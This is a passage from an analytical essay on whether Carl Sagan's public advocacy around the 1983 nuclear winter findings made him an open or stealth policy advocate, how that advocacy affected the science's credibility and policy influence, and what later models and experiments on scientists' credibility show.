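Sagan's mistake was probably to call the question one of policy. Whether an attacker's own country would freeze is a factual question, and answering such questions is a science arbiter's job. The answer is useful to a government that is considering an attack, but it only describes the consequences of one option and leaves the government to weigh them. So the exchange is weak evidence of stealth advocacy. Martin, more strictly, argues that giving any facts can count as entering policy if their policy relevance affected which ones the scientist chose. But by that rule,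 the engineer who tells the council about the dam because the council needs to know could also be entering policy.

The audience drew its own conclusions about policy. In his newspaper column *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'*, Nader wrote that the biggest consequence for strategy was that an attack would be suicide for the attacker, and that civil defence shelters had become "a cruel hoax". Time's headline, *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, linked the findings to a political argument already under way.

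### The argument in *Foreign Affairs*

Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* begins with the principle that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims about less serious matters. Two pages later he announces "one apparently inescapable conclusion", that the world must reduce its nuclear arsenals as rapidly as possible below the level that could "conceivably" cause a climatic catastrophe.

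In these two statements, Sagan asks for strong evidence before anyone believes the prediction, but wants governments to act on a danger that is merely conceivable. Combining these standards can be reasonable but, as with the dam, it requires a judgement about caution as well as evidence. Sagan later makes such a judgement when he says that in such a grave and uncertain matter it is wise to contemplate the worst, especially if its probability is not extremely small.

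After summarising the science, he works through eight numbered points. Two of them mainly describe consequences of the finding. Leaders who understand that a large first strike would be suicidal are less likely to order one. And countries such as India or Brazil could collapse without a bomb falling on them, which gives them a reason to put pressure on the nuclear powers. The other six are things that governments might do in response, and Sagan finds fault with all of them:

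- **Fighting a war below the threshold.** The attacked country would keep much of its nuclear force, and nobody could predict how it would use it.
- **Treaties to limit the size of warheads and spare cities.** Smaller warheads would still start fires. Inspectors could check where missiles were aimed, but an hour later somebody could aim them at cities again.
- **Small, accurate warheads that burrow underground before exploding.** Several thousand of these might not cause a nuclear winter. But they would be ideal for a first strike, and the changeover from older weapons would be long and dangerous.
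- **Shelters.** Most families couldn't afford one that would support them for months, and shelters in the warring countries would do nothing for people elsewhere.
- **Missile defence.** Even on optimistic estimates, 5–30% of attacking warheads would get through, which could be enough to pass the threshold.
- **More desperate measures**, such as moving missile silos into cities so that any attack on them would bring on the catastrophe. These would make war more likely or more dangerous.

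Sagan concludes that none of these is adequate and calls for a cut of more than 90%. He also supports smaller steps in the short run, including better communication between governments. A 90% cut would leave about 1,800 of the 18,000 strategic warheads, which is within his range for the threshold. But he says that prudent policy would assume a threshold below the bottom of that range. Getting below the range, to fewer than 500 warheads, would take a cut of more than 97%.

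Parts of this survey look like honest brokering. Sagan discusses options that he dislikes, gives their advantages, and invites others to explore further implications. But his numbered list leaves out the option of keeping large arsenals to deter war, which was the main rival to his own policy. He discusses that option more briefly several pages later, saying that it means trusting the fate of civilisation to every future leader of a nuclear power and to the reliability of their machines.

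Sagan also judges his own proposal, deep cuts, less strictly than he judges burrowing warheads. He objects to burrowing warheads partly because the changeover would be dangerous. He acknowledges that deep cuts would have a dangerous stage too, when a fairly small first strike could destroy almost all of the remaining silos. He replies that both sides would have kept a retaliatory force that an attacker couldn't destroy. He may well have been right, but the same reply might have helped the case for burrowing warheads.

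To get from the climate calculations to a 90% cut, Sagan needs all the kinds of bridging premise that the dam engineer needed, plus one about caution. He states most of them, though only some as his own opinion:

| Bridging premise | Sagan's position | How he presents it |
|---|---|---|
| **How bad the outcome would be** | Extinction is about a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions, because it also prevents some 500 trillion future lives. | As personal ("For me") |
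| **How cautious to be** | Governments should plan for a threshold lower than the estimates suggest. | As what prudence requires |
| **Whether cuts would work** | Well below the threshold, no accident or act of madness could cause a nuclear winter. | As a consequence of the findings |
| **What cuts would cost** | Around 1,000 warheads would still deter an attack. The technical side of disarmament might cost a hundredth of world military spending. | Deterrence as established by history, the expense as "I believe" |
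| **What dangers cuts create** | With enough effort, the two sides could negotiate the reductions safely. | As something there is "no reason to doubt" |
| **Whether an alternative is better** | No other response is adequate. | As the result of his survey, with an occasional "I think" |

Sagan also writes that "for myself" he would much prefer a world where safety didn't depend on leaders and machines. He is less open about his values in the closing summary, where he states that "no national rivalry or ideological confrontation justifies putting the species at risk" and that "accordingly" there is a critical need for cuts. The first statement is a moral claim, but it comes straight after several findings and he words it like them. Someone who read only the introduction and the summary could easily mistake the recommendation for another scientific result.

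Judged by the three-part test, the article clearly narrows the options, and Sagan acknowledges this. The subtitle itself mentions "policy implications". The article meets the third part of the test only in places, because he states his values in the middle but not in the passages that most people would remember.

### The clash with Richard Perle

Sagan made his case to Congress in September 1984, at a House hearing titled *Climatic, biological, and strategic effects of nuclear war* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1984). Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the hydrogen bomb, also testified, as did Soviet scientists. Congress also required the Department of Defense to report on the climatic effects of nuclear war and their implications for strategy, arms control and civil defence.

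The department's report came out in March 1985. Its officials accepted that smoke from a nuclear war might cause freezing temperatures worldwide, but they saw no need to re-examine American strategy. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* describes how two House subcommittees discussed the report on 14 March. Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used the study to justify the administration's policies instead of reconsidering them. He said it would earn a D as a student's paper, or a C minus if he was in a good mood. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he hadn't heard "a word of science" from Sagan, only "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement" that didn't deserve even an F.

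Perle argued that the best protection against nuclear winter was an effective deterrent force. He also defended the administration's research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defence in space known as "Star Wars". Sagan called the plan a wildly expensive "Maginot Line in the sky", after the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. He said you would have to be "really loony-tunes" to bet the human race on it.

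Sagan was openly an advocate here. He rejected a policy by name, at a hearing that was partly about policy, and made it plain that he cared about the survival of humanity. The joke about grades blurred two complaints. One was that the report had ignored the effects on food production, plants, animals and society, and a scientist is well placed to point out such gaps. The other was that it drew the wrong lesson for strategy, a subject on which a professor's judgment carries much less weight. Perle confused matters too, by faulting a witness for talking about policy when Congress had asked about it. By November 1987 Sagan's role was clear. He and the physicist Richard Garwin faced Perle and a lieutenant general in an event billed as "a policy debate", Spacewatch's *Is the Strategic Defense Initiative in the National Interest?* (1987).

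Perle's position shows that people could accept nuclear winter without accepting Sagan's conclusion. The Pentagon accepted the basic finding but reached the opposite conclusion, because its officials thought that a strong nuclear force made war less likely. According to Martin, Sagan assumed that nobody could trust leaders and technical safeguards indefinitely, while defenders of existing policy assumed that leaders would go on behaving responsibly, as they had since 1945. Martin found a similar split in Australia. The government cited nuclear winter to support its alliance with the United States, arguing that removing American bases wouldn't protect the country from it. Barrie Pittock, the country's most prominent nuclear winter scientist, argued against the alliance.

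Even supporters of disarmament could disagree about what to do next. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for arms control, thought nuclear winter might strengthen the long-term case for major reductions, but said these "obviously" couldn't be achieved quickly.

A simple calculation shows how much depended on values. Suppose that a war fought with the existing arsenals would have a 10% chance of causing extinction, that deep cuts would remove this chance, and that a war without extinction counts as a loss of 1. Sagan mentions people who thought extinction only about ten times worse than a war that killed several hundred million, because about ten times as many people would die. For them, the expected loss from a war with existing arsenals is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. They should favour the cuts unless the cuts would make war more than 1.9 times as likely.

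If extinction is a million times worse, as Sagan believed, the expected loss is about 100,000, and almost no increase in the chance of war could outweigh the benefit of the cuts. Someone with Sagan's values could hardly avoid this conclusion, but he had introduced those values with the words "For me". Someone who didn't share them, and who feared that deep cuts would double the risk of war, could accept all of his climate science and still agree with Perle.

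### What the co-authors did

The other four members of TTAPS left most of the public argument to Sagan, which suited both sides. Three of them, Toon, Ackerman and Pollack, worked for the government whose policy Sagan was attacking. They were at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine reports that Pollack asked Sagan for help, and that Sagan got the director to drop his objections. It also cites the writer David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors and says that Sagan was not a major contributor to the paper's science, but that the group needed his fame to get through the controversy they expected.

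In Pielke's terms, the co-authors acted mainly as pure scientists. When critics questioned the work in *Nature*, all five replied with a defence of the science, *"Nuclear winter" to be taken seriously* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, 1984). Toon went on to study the climatic effects of smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. Turco later moved closer to Sagan's role, and in 1990 he and Sagan published the book *A Path Where No Man Thought: Nuclear Winter and the End of the Arms Race*.

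The co-authors weren't completely separate from the advocacy. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan thanks Toon and Turco among more than thirty people who discussed the article or reviewed a draft, though he says none of them is responsible for his conclusions. Concern about policy also influenced the biological paper in *Science*, which Sagan signed but the other four did not. Ehrlich and his colleagues say openly in the paper that they based it on a severe war of 10,000 megatons because they thought decision-makers should know what the worst scenarios could do.

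The group was less open in 1986, after Russell Seitz, a critic at Harvard, claimed that politics had driven the whole project. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, the five authors, including Sagan, defended their peer review and disparaged Seitz's scientific credentials. Martin notes that they denied any political influence without discussing it. Sagan had been campaigning for years by then. He could have said that he wanted disarmament, that he had argued for it under his own name, and that readers should judge the calculations separately.

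### Open advocate or stealth advocate?

The best case for calling Sagan a stealth advocate rests on the campaign as a whole. The conference presented only science, and Sagan was probably already drafting his policy article, since it went through many drafts and still appeared that winter. On this view, the organisers used the conference to establish the finding as neutral, and Sagan then used the finding's authority to promote disarmament.

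A stealth advocate hides his recommendation, but Sagan published his at length in a journal that policymakers read. He also discussed the article with people who disagreed with him, including Teller, or showed them a draft. His opponents didn't have to guess at his politics, and they could resist them without attacking the climate models. Perle, for example, accepted that nuclear winter was possible and argued directly against the policy.

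Sagan therefore played several roles. He was a pure scientist in *Science*, raised an alarm in *Parade*, acted as an arbiter when he answered Nader, and was an open issue advocate in *Foreign Affairs* and in Congress. He sometimes wrote like a stealth advocate, most seriously when he called his conclusion "inescapable". He could have avoided this by writing that he favoured deep cuts because he cared about future generations and didn't trust leaders and machines to avoid a nuclear war forever. He says all this in the article, but many pages after announcing the conclusion.

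## Did Sagan's advocacy undermine the nuclear winter findings?

Sagan's advocacy could have undermined the nuclear winter findings by biasing the research, making the results less sound than they looked. It could also have led people to doubt sound results, or turned officials against the disarmament he wanted.

### The assumptions behind the results

Martin makes the most detailed case that politics shaped the research. He examined the TTAPS paper and the companion paper on biological effects by Ehrlich, Sagan and their colleagues, and picked out four assumptions that emphasised the worst outcomes.

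The 100-megaton scenario from Sagan's group seemed to show that even a small war could bring on a nuclear winter. Readers often took it to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities, but the group had assumed 1,000 bombs. In *Nuclear winter: A matter of degrees* (1985), Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman estimated that these would burn about a tenth of the urban area of 1,000 cities. Those were nearly all the cities in the developed countries with more than 100,000 people, and more than 500 million people lived in them.

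TTAPS had also changed their inputs for the 100-megaton war from those in the main case of 5,000 megatons. They doubled the amount of fuel in the areas that burned and the share of each city that counted as its centre. They more than doubled the proportion of burnt fuel that stayed in the air as smoke. Levi and Rothman calculated that these changes together multiplied the smoke by nearly ten. The 100-megaton war therefore produced 60% as much smoke as the main case with only 2% of the explosive power. With the original inputs, it would have produced roughly 6% as much.

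The 100-megaton result supported the second assumption, that nuclear winter had a sharp threshold. Martin calls this idea convenient for policy because it gave governments a level to get below. The physics of smoke gives little reason to expect a sharp threshold, because sunlight dims gradually as smoke is added. The fraction of light that gets through is e^(−*τ*), where *τ* is the optical depth, a measure of how much absorbing material lies in the light's path. Levi and Rothman put the optical depth for the TTAPS main case at about 1.6, counting absorption alone, which would let through 20% of the light from a sun directly overhead. Half as much smoke would let through 45%, and a quarter as much would let through 67%.

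A sudden change could still come from another part of the process. For example, fires above a certain intensity might merge into firestorms and carry their smoke much higher. But that would be a threshold in fire intensity, and the number of warheads needed to cross it would depend on what they hit.

The third assumption simplified the atmosphere to a single vertical column of air, so the TTAPS model could not show winds carrying warmth from the oceans to the land. The TTAPS paper estimated that correcting for this would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts. A fall of 35°C would then become about 25°C inland and 10°C by the sea. The paper discussed the oceans in its text, but its abstract and tables highlighted the uncorrected results for land, and most readers remembered those. Martin says that Ehrlich and his colleagues then applied the land results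 to the whole globe.

Martin's last and strongest objection is to the claim that humans might become extinct. The claim appears only in the summary and conclusion of the biological paper, which lists many hazards without explaining how they would kill everyone. The paper warns of food shortages, for instance, but does not mention that rich countries could stretch their reserves by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals. It also does not consider places likely to escape the worst. Martin suggests Tasmania, a southern hemisphere island with plenty of hydroelectric power, many sheep and few people. The poor support for the extinction claim mattered a great deal because Sagan's policy argument gave extinction so much weight.

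### Did politics cause the bias?

Some evidence counts against the charge that TTAPS looked for the worst case. In March 1984 scientists from a US Air Force laboratory visited four research centres to assess the work. They concluded that researchers had been "very responsible" and had chosen middle values where data were scarce (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988, *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*). The Air Force had no obvious reason to favour Sagan, but the scientists its team consulted included Toon, a member of TTAPS, and others who were working on nuclear winter themselves.

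Levi and Rothman's verdict was more mixed. They thought most of the inputs to the TTAPS main case were reasonable, but the area of burning cities was at the top of the range they accepted. They thought an area that large would probably burn only if each side deliberately set fire to the other's cities. One estimate had 60 warheads aimed at Moscow alone, and if many warheads hit the same places, the burned area might be only a quarter as large.

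The history of the main case also suggests that the group was not simply trying to make the result as bad as possible. Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, told Martin that an early draft had used a war of 10,000 megatons. After reviewers commented, the group corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke but also halved the size of the war, and the two changes cancelled out. The group could have kept the larger war and reported twice as much smoke.

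Ehrlich and his colleagues chose the larger war for their biological paper. Martin reads the dispute over such worst cases as a disagreement about what researchers needed to prove. In his account, the proponents set out to show that a catastrophe was possible, while critics such as George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel expected them to establish the most likely outcome with some certainty. Both questions are reasonable to study, but readers are misled if they take evidence that a catastrophe is possible as a forecast that it would happen.

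The critics made convenient assumptions too. Some compared the smoke to volcanic dust, which had never caused anything like a nuclear winter, but soot absorbs far more sunlight. The physicist S. Fred Singer argued that smouldering fires would help keep the ground warm. According to Muench and colleagues, he calculated that the fires could supply 50 watts per square metre. The climate modellers Starley Thompson, Stephen Schneider and Curt Covey replied that this might be true close to a fire, but that the heat averaged about 1 watt per square metre over the land between 30 and 70 degrees north, compared with a loss of 200 to 300 watts of sunlight.

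Martin also examined the main figures' positions in earlier disputes. Ehrlich had warned for years that human activity was endangering the environment. Singer had disputed that supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer, and John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had long attacked predictions of environmental doom. In nearly every case, people took the same view of nature's fragility as they had before. This makes it unlikely that public advocacy biased the research. Sagan's outlook probably influenced both his choice of worst cases and his decision to campaign, and he would have had that outlook even if he had never campaigned.

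Politics more clearly influenced the choice of subject. The Swedish journal *Ambio* commissioned the 1982 paper by Crutzen and Birks for a special issue on nuclear war, while the peace movement was growing. They set out to study damage to the ozone layer, found that the newer, smaller warheads would do much less of it than people feared, and then considered the effects of smoke. Although political interest led them to the subject, their ozone finding differed from what campaigners were saying.

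### The 1986 reappraisal

Thompson and Schneider worked at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and had helped produce one of the first three-dimensional models of nuclear winter. In 1986 they published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*, the journal that had carried Sagan's policy argument. Their new model included rain washing smoke out of the air, particles clumping together, and the effect of smoke on infrared radiation, the heat that the ground gives off. Smoke traps some of this heat, and including that effect alone made the modelled surface about 6°C warmer.

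For a given amount of smoke, the cooling was much smaller than in earlier studies. Thompson and Schneider suggested that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name for the likely effects. They abandoned the most extreme temperature estimates, and Martin reports that they joined other researchers in discounting or qualifying the sharp threshold. They kept the basic claim that a large nuclear war could disrupt the climate and affect countries that had taken no part in it, and they resisted attempts to present their work as a rejection of nuclear winter.

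Singer was wrong about the smouldering fires, but he deserves some credit for pointing to infrared effects, which did matter. In 1984 he argued that they could offset part of the cooling, especially if smoke particles clumped together. Thompson, Schneider and Covey replied that the change in the particles' infrared effect would be small.

Two members of TTAPS, Ackerman and Turco, also helped write an international assessment, published in 1986, that Martin cites for its doubts about the threshold. Sagan's campaign therefore didn't prevent his collaborators from qualifying the idea on which he had based his disarmament target. If advocacy had taken over the research, they would have had good reason to defend the threshold.

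### Seitz's charges and the TTAPS reply

Russell Seitz made the fullest attack on the project's motives in autumn 1986 in *The National Interest*, a conservative foreign policy journal, and a version then appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. Seitz argued that the peace movement had prompted the work, that TTAPS had filled their model with assumptions that gave the results they wanted, and that they had avoided peer review. He called the result "worst-case analysis run amok". Martin notes that Seitz had a political position too, favouring the maintenance of American military strength against the Soviet Union.

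The charge about peer review is weak, because outside scientists had examined the work in April 1983 and *Science* had reviewed the paper. Seitz had better grounds for complaining about the order of events. According to *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), the group held its heavily publicised Washington conference while waiting for the journal's review.

Seitz supported his case with dismissive remarks by eminent scientists. Martin wrote to the scientists and asked whether Seitz had quoted them correctly:

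| Scientist | Remark quoted by Seitz | Reply to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| **Freeman Dyson** | "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" | Did not believe he had said it, but couldn't prove it |
| **Richard Feynman** | TTAPS didn't know what they were talking about | Couldn't remember whether the quotation was accurate |
| **Jonathan Katz** | "Humbug" | Confirmed it |
| **Victor Weisskopf** | The science was "terrible", but perhaps the psychology was good | Didn't remember it, but might have called the science "unreliable" |

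None of the four was an active researcher on nuclear winter, so even accurate quotations would have been weak evidence about the climate. The quotations still mattered in a public dispute because Sagan had been citing endorsements from scientists.

The TTAPS authors replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that other studies had confirmed their work, and they pointed to the American Physical Society prize they had shared with Crutzen and Birks. But they misrepresented some of the evidence about the quotations. They wrote that Weisskopf "forcefully" denied his remark, but he told Martin that he might have said something close to it and that nuclear winter was plausible but not yet proved.

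They handled a remark about climate models in a similar way. Seitz, citing Kosta Tsipis of MIT, had quoted a Soviet scientist as calling the models "toys". TTAPS replied that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". Tsipis's account is that he had told Seitz about a Soviet criticism of one-dimensional models, and that Seitz had made it sound as if it applied to three-dimensional ones too. Seitz disputed this. Tsipis and Sagan agreed that the distinction would be hard to explain to newspaper readers, so Sagan would say only that Tsipis denied having discussed three-dimensional models. The published letter simplified this further, saying that Tsipis denied everything.

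In an unpublished letter, Turco also described Seitz as a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper. Martin found that Seitz had a post at Harvard and had published peer-reviewed work as main author. Turco's errors don't affect whether smoke would cool the Earth, but they suggest that the group damaged its reputation partly by how it answered critics, and it could have avoided that damage without giving up advocacy.

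### Why the finding lost standing

Many of the scientists who attacked nuclear winter would probably have done so even if its proponents had been less outspoken. Singer and Maddox had histories of opposing environmental alarms. Edward Teller, who worked at Livermore, favoured a nuclear build-up, and the finding threatened the case for one. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer", according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), but his scientific complaint was about uncertainty. In 1984 he described severe climate change as "dubious rather than robust", and conceded that nobody had ruled it out.

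Seitz, by contrast, devoted much of his article to the campaign itself, including its use of the media and its testimonials, so without the campaign he would have had much less to write about. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review by three physicists at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, also concludes that advocacy did some harm. Some officials dismissed nuclear winter because its predictions suited the existing politics of scientists such as Sagan. The physicists think this gave officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the results, although most of the scientists behind them had stayed out of politics. They add that later work has largely discredited the idea that the science was only politics.

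Critics could use Sagan's advocacy as an excuse to dismiss the nuclear winter findings, but that does not mean it caused the loss of confidence in them. The Pentagon accepted the basic finding in March 1985, well after Sagan's articles and television appearances. If his advocacy had destroyed the finding's credibility, it should have done so by then among the people most hostile to his policy. The revised numbers of 1986 better explain why confidence in the most severe predictions fell, because they gave even sympathetic scientists a reason to change their minds.

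The publicity probably made that change more damaging. Journalists had covered darkness, freezing and extinction more than the limits of the models. When researchers later produced milder results, as is normal in a young field, the public could easily see a retreat. Turco and others published a further appraisal in January 1990, and the *New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back" the same month. A smaller claim in 1983 would have needed less revision.

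Attention then fell much further than the science can explain. Scouras and colleagues found that improved models in the early 1990s still predicted that land would cool by an average of 10 to 20°C after a large nuclear war. Yet by 1994 researchers had almost stopped publishing on the subject, and they did not resume until 2007. The main reason was the end of the Cold War, which made such a war seem unlikely. Scouras and colleagues also blame disagreement over policy, persistent uncertainty, and the mixing of science with politics.

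How much of the loss each cause explains is a matter of judgement. Scouras and colleagues left newspaper coverage and public opinion out of their review, and Martin did not measure belief before and after the campaign. The record best fits a modest effect, in which advocacy gave opponents material and made later corrections more damaging but did not create most of the opposition or the scientific doubts.

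### The effect on policy

Sagan's campaign brought nuclear winter to the attention of people who could have acted on it. An earlier warning about ozone suggests that the publicity helped. In the mid-1970s scientists warned that nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer, but they didn't mount a large media campaign. According to Martin, the warning became a major political issue only years later, when the journalist Jonathan Schell took it up. Martin thinks the weakness of the peace movement in the 1970s was part of the reason, so the lack of a campaign may not fully explain the delay. Congress also didn't depend entirely on Sagan. It held a hearing on the paper by Crutzen and Birks in September 1982, a year before his *Parade* article.

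The attention to nuclear winter did not lead to the policy Sagan wanted. The White House science adviser, George Keyworth, called the Pentagon's 1985 report "mostly mush", and Congress asked for a fuller one. The second report, in March 1986, repeated that the science was uncertain and that existing policy was sound. It drew on Teller's criticisms, recommended modernising Western defences and argued that the Strategic Defense Initiative would deal with the problem.

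Malhotra and Jaworek, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, use declassified documents to show that some officials and analysts took the finding more seriously in private. A study at Livermore had confirmed the TTAPS conclusions in general terms while listing many uncertainties that needed research. In its reports to Congress, the Pentagon treated these uncertainties as a reason not to change policy. Malhotra and Jaworek also report that, after a Pentagon briefing, NATO promoted research that played down the environmental effects of nuclear war and stopped funding research on the subject.

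J.J. Gertler, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US military, explained in January 1985 why the finding was awkward. The United States had promised to defend its European allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. If the Soviet Union believed that fear of a nuclear winter would stop the Americans from keeping that promise, it might risk a conventional invasion. Public acceptance of the finding could also cause a crisis of confidence within NATO. These problems came from the finding itself and would have existed even if a less political scientist had announced it.

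Gertler recommended avoiding cities and forests, using smaller and more accurate weapons, and encouraging Soviet planners to take the danger seriously, rather than scrapping most of the US arsenal. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), a review essay in the journal *World Politics*, found the same pattern in the wider debate. Hawks used the finding to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons and missile defence, while doves used it to argue for arms control or disarmament. A smaller group in the centre was more flexible.

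The essay also notes that the Pentagon had not adopted the proposals for smaller warheads and different targets. It still wanted large warheads, and its plans still included attacks on cities. If Sagan's politics had been the main obstacle, proposals from strategists who disagreed with him should have done better. Their failure suggests that the Pentagon resisted changes to its plans regardless of who proposed them.

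The effect on Soviet policy is harder to judge. Soviet officials said science had proved nuclear winter, and they used the finding to criticise American plans for a limited nuclear war. Leon Gouré, an American political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign of any effect on Soviet strategy or civil defence. He thought Soviet sources cited the finding only to press the United States to accept their arms control proposals. But he said this before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Martin thought some scientists close to Gorbachev had used nuclear winter to influence his disarmament proposals.

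Both superpowers later made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals, and some nuclear winter scientists have claimed part of the credit. Scouras and colleagues call this claim speculative because there is no definitive evidence for it. They conclude that the debate changed few minds and had "essentially no policy impact". Malhotra and Jaworek also find no evident effect on plans for using nuclear weapons. But they say research that built on TTAPS helped inspire a series of conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty came into force in 2021, but its support comes from countries without nuclear weapons.

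There is little evidence that Sagan's advocacy set back disarmament. He called for cuts of more than 90%, which most officials thought dangerous for other reasons. A more modest proposal might have won more support, but Gertler's experience gives some reason to doubt it.

### The science in 2025 and 2026

Research since 2007 has used much better climate models. One of the first new studies of a large war between the United States and Russia found that it would cool the world by 7 to 8°C and reduce rain and snowfall by 45%, with effects lasting for years. In 2019 the same group repeated the work with a different model and got consistent results. These calculations started with an assumed amount of smoke, up to 150 million tonnes, already high in the atmosphere.

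Scientists disagree mainly about how the smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Michael Mills and colleagues calculated in 2014 that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C after five years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter in any simulation. Their simulated fires had less to burn and sent less smoke into the upper atmosphere. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the simulated fire was not typical of a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city.

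A third group, at Livermore, then found that the smoke would rise higher than earlier studies had suggested. The resulting climate effect was larger than the Los Alamos estimate but did not last as long as Mills and colleagues had predicted. This result complicates Ross's account of a long-standing division between university scientists who find severe effects and weapons laboratories that play them down. He is right that the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, but that interest alone does not explain Livermore's result.

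The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the evidence at Congress's request. The committee divided the problem into steps, from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and the uncertainty grows with each step. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand fires much less well. They have poor data on how much fuel modern cities contain, whether rubble would burn like standing buildings, and how much soot rain would remove.

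The committee described four possible wars for future studies, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It ran no models of its own and did not say how any of these wars would affect the climate. It noted that some older studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads would be used, which no longer reflects the world's arsenals. Ross adds that the committee mostly avoided saying which existing studies were more credible. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist on the committee, had come away convinced that rising smoke and the amount of fuel at the target are important. A UN panel is due to report in 2027.

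Studies largely support the central mechanism that TTAPS proposed, in which the world cools substantially if fires put enough soot high in the atmosphere. It is still uncertain whether a particular war would put that much soot there, so the National Academies' report neither confirms nor refutes the prediction of a nuclear winter. The extreme temperatures in the original paper no longer hold as general predictions, and the claim about extinction never had much support.

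Sagan's climatic threshold has less support. The National Academies mention thresholds in the thickness of the smoke, but these are points beyond which more smoke would block little extra light, not a safe number of warheads. One of the 2007 studies found that attacks totalling little more than one megaton could disturb the climate more than anything in recorded history, which would make an arsenal of 500 warheads unsafe. If the Los Alamos group is right, the danger begins with larger wars or cities that burn more easily. Either way, the number of warheads is a poor guide to the danger, because 500 warheads would produce far more smoke over city centres than over missile silos in open country.

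## What do experiments show about advocacy and scientists' credibility?

Experiments can compare, on a small scale, how people respond to a scientist with and without advocacy. Researchers can't rerun 1983 without Sagan's campaign to see whether more people would have accepted nuclear winter. In an experiment, they can show some people a scientist's factual statement and others the same statement with a recommendation added. Because people are assigned to a version at random, a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the recommendation.

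Opponents of advocacy predict that people will trust a scientist or their findings less once the scientist argues for a policy, and many scientists worry about this. In a survey cited by Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, 58% of scientists were willing to engage in advocacy but only 29% did so.

The prediction runs together several outcomes that can change separately. Suppose the engineer who gives the dam a 10% chance of failing also campaigns to drain the reservoir. The campaign could affect:

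- **trust in the speaker**, or whether residents think the engineer is competent and honest
- **belief in the finding**, or whether they accept the figure of 10%
- **support for the policy**, or whether they want to drain the reservoir
- **trust in experts as a whole**, or whether they will listen to the next engineer.

A farmer who depends on the reservoir might come to dislike the engineer and still believe the figure.

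### The choice of policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. They published the results in 2017. A member of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

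Several versions resemble roles that Pielke or Roussos describes. In one, Wilson reported new evidence, as a pure scientist would. In another, he discussed the risks and benefits of a range of policies, as an honest broker would. In a third, he raised an alarm by calling for action without saying what action. In two others, he was an issue advocate, arguing in one for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants and in the other for more nuclear plants.

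People found Wilson about equally credible in every version except the one on nuclear power. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that his credibility fell "only slightly" in that version. People's view of the scientific community hardly changed. They trusted Wilson no more as an even-handed broker than as an advocate on coal.

Kotcher and colleagues suggest that some readers wrongly thought nuclear power was a major cause of climate change, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*. Such readers would reasonably doubt a climate scientist who recommended nuclear power. Readers who simply disliked it could have reacted the same way.

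The advocacy was mild. Participants saw only a post promoting an interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, and may have had more freedom to advocate than other scientists would. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned colleagues not to treat the study as a "green light".

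Some of the same researchers then tested whether calling for a controversial policy damages a scientist's credibility more than calling for a widely accepted one. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, gave 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version described only the dangers. The others added a call for a law, either one that most people would accept or a more controversial one. Participants then rated Wilson on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 8.

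In *Correction*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) replaced several figures after finding errors in their data. The table gives the corrected changes in Wilson's score relative to the version that described only the dangers. Bold marks changes that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Topic | Less controversial law | More controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| **Flu** | +0.22 (signs about hand-washing) | **−0.38** (compulsory flu shots) |
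| **Severe weather** | **+0.28** (weather alerts) | **+0.26** (limits on coastal building) |
| **Climate change** | **+0.30** (tax rebates for solar panels) | −0.01 (new regulation) |
| **Marijuana** | −0.05 (warning labels) | −0.17 (limits on medical use) |

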